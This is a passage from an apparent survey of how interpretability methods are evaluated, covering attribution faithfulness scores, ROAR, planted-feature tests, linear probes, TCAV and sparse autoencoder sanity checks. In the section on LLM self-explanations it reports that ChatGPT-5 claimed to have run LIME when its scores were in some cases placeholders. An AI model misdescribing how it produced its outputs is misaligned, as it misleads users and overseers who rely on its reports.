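Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the features an attribution method identifies as important are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept. A good attribution should produce a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second.

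Suppose two smoke detectors are connected to an alarm that goes off if either detects smoke. The model is $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, both detectors read 1, and removing a detector means setting it to 0. Removing one detector doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to set off the alarm. If the alarm required both, the model would be $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

| Model at $(1, 1)$ | Features named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
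|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 (best) | 0 (best) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 (best) | 0 (best) |

For the first alarm, the explanation "$x_1$" does well on one score and badly on the other. Both results are reasonable, because one score measures whether the output needs $x_1$ and the other measures whether $x_1$ is enough to produce it. An explanation that names both detectors gets perfect scores for both alarms, but it does not show that the alarms work differently.

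Deletion has the same problem. For the first alarm, the output stays at 1 when one detector is removed and drops to 0 when the other is removed too, whichever goes first. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this kind of test wrongly judges the first feature removed to be useless.

### What replaces a removed feature

Like LIME's sampling, deletion produces images unlike the training data, so the class score may fall even if the deleted pixels carried little evidence. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered photographs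 still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

The replacement value can also change which method wins. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Their deletion score is the average fall in the class score over $L$ steps:

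$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\,\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big] \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. Gradient times input ranked first when the average colour replaced the deleted pixels, and SHAP ranked first when random colours replaced them.

They also ran the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should change the output as little as possible. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best, and gradient times input did worst. An edge detector can do well on this test without any access to the network because it gives its lowest scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting over part of a flat area removes little information.

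### Scores for a single map

A doctor who looks at one patient's heat map needs to know whether that map is faithful, but most published scores are averages over thousands of images. Tomsett and colleagues checked whether their scores ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

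$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1 and random rankings give 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, the same score had an alpha of 0.37, or 0.13 if random colours replaced the deleted pixels.

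Different scores for the same maps also correlated weakly. Another common score is computed by deleting one pixel at a time and correlating the changes in output with the pixels' attributions. Across images, its rank correlation with the deletion score was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. All of these results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

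Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, look at the whole distribution of score drops instead of the average. In one example, they use DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, to explain a network that classifies time series. Corrupting the 15% of time points with the highest attributions lowered the normalized class score by 0.66 on average. The drop was large for some series, whose highlighted points clustered in the burst of rapid oscillation that determined the class, and close to zero for others, whose highlighted points were spread over the whole series. Wei and colleagues measure this variation with the distribution's skewness (its asymmetry) and kurtosis (the weight of its tails). They found that methods with good averages also tended to be more consistent across samples. A small drop does not prove that the attributions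 are wrong, however, because some inputs lie so far from the decision boundary that corrupting even the right points has little effect.

### Scoring maps that explain nothing

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 scores by applying them to nine real methods and three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of every image. They used two networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and one network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

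A good measure of faithfulness should rank all three dummy methods near the bottom, but none of the six faithfulness scores did so for every network and dataset. The deletion score and a version that deletes patches ranked random noise highly on ResNet-50. Another score, which checks whether the output rises steadily as more important pixels are added, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

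Stassin and colleagues also tried black, white and two kinds of random colour as replacement values. The patch-deletion score ranked the methods similarly with all four, with rank correlations above 0.85. For the pixel-deletion score, some correlations were below 0.2. One method's advantage over another on pixel deletion therefore means little unless it holds for several replacement values.

### Retraining after removal

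Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) because altered images are unlike those the original network was trained on. They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more the new network's accuracy fell, the better the attribution method scored. They repeated the training five times for each setting.

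The worst possible ranking of features puts the informative ones last. In a test on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, removing features in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR, which retrains the model after features are removed, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

On three large image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Squaring the attributions made these methods slightly better than random. Since squaring mainly moves pixels with strongly negative attributions up the ranking, part of the failure came from treating those pixels as unimportant. SmoothGrad was also no better than random, but two of its variants did far better. One averages the squared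 gradients from noisy copies of the image, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

ROAR measures how much information the remaining data gives a new network, which may rely on different features from the original. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only $x_1$ when $x_2$ would work equally well. After $x_1$ is removed, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that features can be redundant and remove pixels in several stages, so that accuracy drops visibly once the last copy of the information is gone, but this does not show which copy the original network used.

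The shape of an attribution map also affects its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph without using any explanation. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed random pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. The rectangle therefore scores much better as an explanation under ROAR, although neither choice depends on the network.

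They then blurred existing maps. Let $A$ be a map, $\tilde A$ its blurred version, $X$ the image and $Z$ the model and method that produced the map. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model:

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A slight blur nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score from ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases, in 78 of 81. Many of the gains were small, and the results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

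This may help explain why the two SmoothGrad variants did so well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the ROAR scores.

Wei and colleagues describe another way to avoid strange inputs, which is to include corrupted examples when training the original network. The network being tested is then the same one being explained, but only someone who controls its training can do this.

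### Planting the answer

Zhou and colleagues altered datasets so that an accurate model had to use features they had chosen. In their main image experiment, they randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of two similar bird species, then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. The birds' appearance no longer predicted the label, so a model could do much better than 50% only by detecting the alteration. A correct attribution map should therefore put nearly all its attribution on the altered region.

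They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently put nearly all the attribution on the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it. Many methods found a watermark more easily than its absence, even though a missing watermark was an equally good reason for a negative prediction. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, which people are most likely to overlook.

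One text experiment gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article in each review to "the" or "a" depending on its label. An attention-based network predicted the labels with more than 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles, since the labels were otherwise random. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

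Random labels are important to this design. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares attributions between pairs of models that are known to differ in which features should matter, and reports that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a model trained to recognize backgrounds might ignore a foreground object even if the object also predicts the label, so a method that gives the object a low score could be right. They found a similar fault in a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, which paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. A network could do well using either the animal or the background alone, so the background was not necessarily the correct attribution.

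Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, obtain the right answer from the model's formula instead. Their models are sums of separate parts, some of which combine several features:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

$D_j$ is the set of features used by part $j$ of the model. The model $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ has two parts, with $D_1 = \{x_1, x_2\}$ and $D_2 = \{x_3\}$. For the input $(2, 3, 1)$, the first two features together contribute 6 and the third contributes 1. Feature scores of 3, 3 and 1 are correct, but so are 1, 5 and 1, because the formula does not determine how to divide the 6 between the first two features. On thousands of such models, SHAP did better than LIME and three other methods, but all five got worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

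Planted tests are limited because real networks may be harder to explain. A watermark is a simple, local feature, and a trained network can rarely be written as a short sum. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its fully synthetic settings may look primitive, and compares them to a laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

### Why methods disagree

Two methods can both be correct and still give different explanations. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, builds on earlier work with colleagues that distinguished additive explanations from selective ones. An additive explanation divides the output among the features. A selective explanation is the smallest set of features that is enough to keep the output almost the same. For the first smoke alarm, SHAP's additive explanation assigns 1/2 to each detector, while either detector alone is an equally good selective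 explanation. Ranking the methods without first choosing which kind of explanation is wanted would penalize one of them for producing the other kind.

Camburu tests selective explanations on a network with two stages. The first stage selects some words from a text, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. We know much more about which words matter in this network than in an ordinary one, but not everything, because the first stage reads the whole text. A word it rejects can still affect the prediction by changing which words it selects.

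Methods with the same aim can also disagree because they use different baselines or neighbourhoods, or because one of them is wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer cite a study that found that post-hoc explanations often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the disagreement. A score can help only after the user has chosen which question to ask and what comparison to make.

### Post-hoc methods against a model's own explanations

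Researchers can also ask a language model to score the features itself. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared such self-explanations with post-hoc methods. The model's task was to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. They tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets.

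The faithfulness test removes the top 10% to 90% of features and measures the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. Lower is better. The post-hoc methods scored below 0.1, and the models' self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. A second test measures how often a suggested change to a record reverses the model's answer. For changes to whole fields, such as a title or price, 82 to 100% of the post-hoc methods' suggestions worked, compared with 63 to 81% of the models' own.

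The post-hoc methods had an advantage because they alter records and observe how the answer changes, and the scores are computed the same way. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer changes, so its suggestions always worked, as expected. The comparison is good evidence that the self-explanations often miss the features whose removal matters most, but weaker evidence that the post-hoc explanations are faithful in any other sense. For instance, CERTA's rankings of fields changed considerably depending on whether it scored whole fields or single words. The average rank correlation between the two versions was 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude, although both versions did well on the deletion test.

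When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had computed their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but in several cases said the values were placeholders. The self-explanations were still useful for guiding the post-hoc search. Restricting it mostly to features the models had named gave nearly the same faithfulness with 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. The models had presumably named most of the important features but ranked them badly.

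### Which scores bear on faithfulness

Some common scores measure properties other than faithfulness. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. It therefore tests localization, and it gives a low score to a faithful map of a network that relies on the background. Stability scores measure how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. In tests by Stassin and colleagues, a fixed spot at the center of the image was ideal by two stability scores because it never changes. Random noise did well on the randomization tests because it changes every time.

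Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* proposes a score that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Tan masks random parts of the image and checks whether the parts that most affect the prediction also most affect the map. But the score measures changes in the map by rank correlation, which stays the same if every attribution changes sign, so a map and its exact reverse get the same score even though they highlight opposite parts of the image.

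Deletion, insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness bear on faithfulness because they run the network being explained. They test only whether the output depends on certain features when a particular value replaces them. ROAR tests whether the highlighted features carry information that a newly trained network cannot find in the remaining features, so it reveals more about the data than about the original network. Planted tests measure faithfulness most directly, but only for a network built for the test.

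Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain the real model. A hospital could shuffle the diagnoses on its X-rays, add a faint watermark to the images now labelled positive, and train a network of the same type on them. If the method doesn't highlight the watermark, the hospital has little reason to be reassured when the method highlights nothing suspicious in the real network.

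## Probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

Attribution methods explain an output by pointing to parts of the input. Probes, concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders are meant to identify what the activations between input and output contain, such as the tense of a verb or the presence of stripes in a photograph. With a probe or a concept activation vector, the user names the concept in advance, while a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate concepts without labels. All three usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation further along the direction contains more of the concept.

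### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible values of the property $y$. Each row of $A$ is the direction for one value, and that value's score depends on how far the activation extends along it. Training changes only $A$ and $b$ and leaves the network fixed. Some researchers use a small neural network (an MLP) as the probe, which can also find information that no single direction carries.

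A flexible probe may score well because it has learned the task from its training labels, even if the activations hold little information about the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so that "dog" might have tag 17 in all sentences. ELMo had no reason to encode these tags, and a probe could get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

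$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags (97.3% versus 97.2%), but it memorizes random tags far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It also tended to mislabel "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", probably because it had learned to combine the final "s" with other cues.

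Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network that received the same word vectors, the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is often enough to guess a word's part of speech.

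*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, because activations encode which word is present and the word determines the label. The paper's own probing method reached 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is good at memorizing or that word identity is easy to read from the layer.

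A control task is most useful when it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends on how early in the reasoning the state occurs, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Their probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

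No control task can show that the network uses what the probe finds. The toy network from the first section does not use age, yet the probe for age would have very high selectivity, because a probe with two weights and a constant can memorize almost nothing.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 that combines a probe with a gradient, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, the user collects pictures of striped things and random other pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. For each zebra picture $x$, the method then computes how the class score $S$ would change if the activation moved slightly along $v$:

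$$D(x) = \nabla_h S(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $D(x)$ is positive. The user repeats the procedure with other sets of random pictures and rejects the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from those of "concepts" built from random pictures.

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score depends on the rest of the network. In the toy network, the direction for age is $(1, -1)$ and the gradient of the output is $(1, 1)$, so the product is 0, correctly showing that age has no effect. But the result can be wrong if the examples are poorly chosen. Suppose the patients chosen to represent old age also have slightly raised temperatures, with an average of $a = 4$ and $t = 1$, while the comparison patients average 0 on both. Using the difference between the average activations, $(5, -3)$, as the concept vector gives a product of 2 for every patient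 and a TCAV score of 100%, although age still has no effect on the output. Repeating the procedure with other comparison patients would not reveal the error, because it would recur each time.

Even with good examples, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose a layer holds the two numbers from Haufe and colleagues' example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$, where $Y$ and $X_2$ are unrelated. The weights $(1, 1)$ recover $Y$ exactly, but changing $Y$ alone moves the activation along $(1, 0)$. If the network's output is $X_2$, its gradient is $(0, 1)$. TCAV would find a positive effect along $(1, 1)$ and wrongly suggest that $Y$ matters, even though changing $Y$ would not change the output.

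### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a layer hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. If two features are active, each with a strength of 1, the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore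 works only when few features are active at once.

In general, the hypothesis is that an activation is a sum

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, a_i$$

in which the number of features $M$ exceeds the number of dimensions, but at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i$ are above zero for any input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this as their formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. It may not hold for every concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, in which case a list of directions could only approximate them.

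### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the features and their strengths from a large collection of activations. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $\sigma$ is a function, such as ReLU, that sets many strengths to zero. In the original version, training minimizes

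$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accurate reconstruction. The TopK version has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of activations together, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka autoencoders arrange the dictionary in a hierarchy.

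To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, regard a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. It is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, regardless of how the network uses those activations. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the dictionary that gives the sparsest description consists of the network's own features. This assumption fails when two features always occur together, because a single merged direction would reconstruct them just as well with fewer parts.

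### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, and compared every true feature with the closest direction in the learned dictionary.

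When all features were equally frequent, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of autoencoder, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary.

In a more realistic version, the most frequent features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. With these frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%, so a dictionary can miss the rare features with little effect on the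 variance it explains. The rare features may be the ones that matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

This test was hard because it had many active features for so few dimensions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the dot product of an activation with an inactive feature's direction is typically about 0.45 in size. Among more than 3,000 inactive features, dozens would exceed 1 by chance and look as strong as an active one. An encoder that computes every feature in a single step would therefore make many errors even if it had the true directions. If 160 features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the dot product would typically be only about 0.26 in size. However, the artificial features were independent, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true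 features.

A sparse autoencoder can recover a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature, because the encoder determines when each direction is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines features whose cosine similarity with a dictionary direction was at least 0.90. In 9% of these cases for a well-trained autoencoder, and up to 77% for a degraded one, the matching direction never became active when the feature was present. In a test of 83 concepts, the figure for a published autoencoder on GPT-2 small was 14%.

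### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. In one, the decoder's directions stayed at random values and only the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8.

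They trained these on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. Besides the variance explained and the quality of the descriptions, they used two common tests. Sparse probing chooses the feature that best separates examples of a concept from other examples, and measures how accurately that feature alone identifies the concept. Causal editing transfers selected feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving others alone. The results for BatchTopK with 160 active features were:

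| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. The best baseline for each metric scored about 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained version on interpretability (the accuracy of predictions based on the descriptions), 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The soft-frozen baseline produced the interpretability score, but no single baseline did this well on all three metrics. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

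The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with a given true feature, and infer that the baseline must work without finding such features, but it could still have learned rough versions of them. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new direction, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small losses support their view that the metrics barely depend on precise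 directions.

### Faulty dictionaries or faulty metrics

The artificial test is evidence against the dictionaries, because the right answer was known and three of the four types missed most of it. The tests on real models are mainly evidence against the metrics. If a dictionary with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, the scores can't show whether the trained one has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders.

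The metrics have weaknesses. Sparse probing selects from tens of thousands of features, so some will fit a concept by chance. Causal editing scores can be uninformative. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would leave every other fact intact, and at the later Gemma layer all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Counting the features that affect the output is also unreliable. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found 328 such features in an autoencoder, 225 with a random decoder, and 3,040 with a random encoder, which made nearly every feature active.

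In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for heat maps, rather than the dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies received interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, especially for the larger models. When the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise each time the word appeared, the scores fell to roughly chance level.

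A random network still carries information about its input, so a feature that responds to one word can accurately describe what the network's activations contain. Heap and colleagues found that the autoencoders had mostly learned features of this kind. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but features in random networks remained tied to one or a few words. Both kinds of feature can get high interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network to show which features could have arisen without training.

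### Stability across training runs

If a dictionary contained the network's true features, retraining it from a different random start should recover them. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between two runs if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. Runs shared only 30% of their features for a 131,000-feature dictionary on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a 32,000-feature dictionary on Pythia 160M. On Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of eight others. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run misses concepts that another would find. Autoencoders with the original penalty on feature strengths were more stable than TopK ones, although TopK did best at recovering known features.

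Later studies found higher figures in some settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. Removing unstable features at random damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

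Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of latent space in every run, so they were not pure noise. If a concept occupies a plane, many different pairs of directions can describe it, and each run may produce a different pair. A user can then trust that the region matters without trusting the individual directions.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to contradict this. They found that the most important features were the least stable. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, and in GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not recur in another run. The cause was a single direction, produced by a few extremely large activation values, that accounts for most of the activation variance in many language models. An autoencoder can build the direction $(1, 0)$ by combining features with directions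 $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose second components cancel. Different runs produce different features for building this direction, and removing one feature leaves the other's second component uncancelled, which worsens the model's predictions. These features make up about 1% of a dictionary, so random samples like those of Gerasimov and colleagues would contain few of them. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more stable.

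The same direction inflates the reconstruction score. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.1% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, but this remainder contains most of the content. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remainder unexplained. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Of all the features in the dictionary, however, only 44–68% recurred.

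Stability also depends on how many features may be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when up to 64 could be active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A classifier that used six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, so users can identify features that are likely to be unstable without repeating the training.

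### The case for sparse autoencoders

Peng and colleagues offer the best recent argument that dictionaries find real features. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of features, and the inputs cover enough combinations of those features, then any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the features will learn the most common ones. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

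This goes against a common observation that broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, mostly didn't overlap across collections, and the overlap never exceeded 15%. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew but returned when it grew further, as the theory predicts.

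The theory fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that autoencoders recover frequent features first. But it assumes that training gets close to the best possible reconstruction for the dictionary's size, and in their artificial test it did not. The trained dictionaries explained only 71% of the variance, although the true features would have reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. Persistence also does not show that a network uses a feature, since common words might produce persistent features in a random network too.

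Evidence that a model uses a feature has to come from interventions. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. Amplifying one of these features brought its topic into the model's text almost as reliably as requesting the topic in the prompt. This supports the labels of carefully selected features but provides little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

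*Position* (2025) argues that the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks where the concept is known beforehand, and that their strength is finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For a known concept, a probe trained on labelled examples is more direct. An auditor who does not know which factors bias a hiring model could search a sparse autoencoder's features for ones that predict rejection. If one appeared to represent gaps in employment, the auditor could collect applications with and without such gaps, check that the feature tells them apart, and change the feature's activation inside the network to see whether the decisions change.

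## Decoding a latent space and perturbing its coordinates

A decoder trained to turn activations back into inputs, such as photographs, offers a more visual way to find out what a direction in latent space means. One can change a single number in an activation, decode the result and see how the picture changes.

### The procedure

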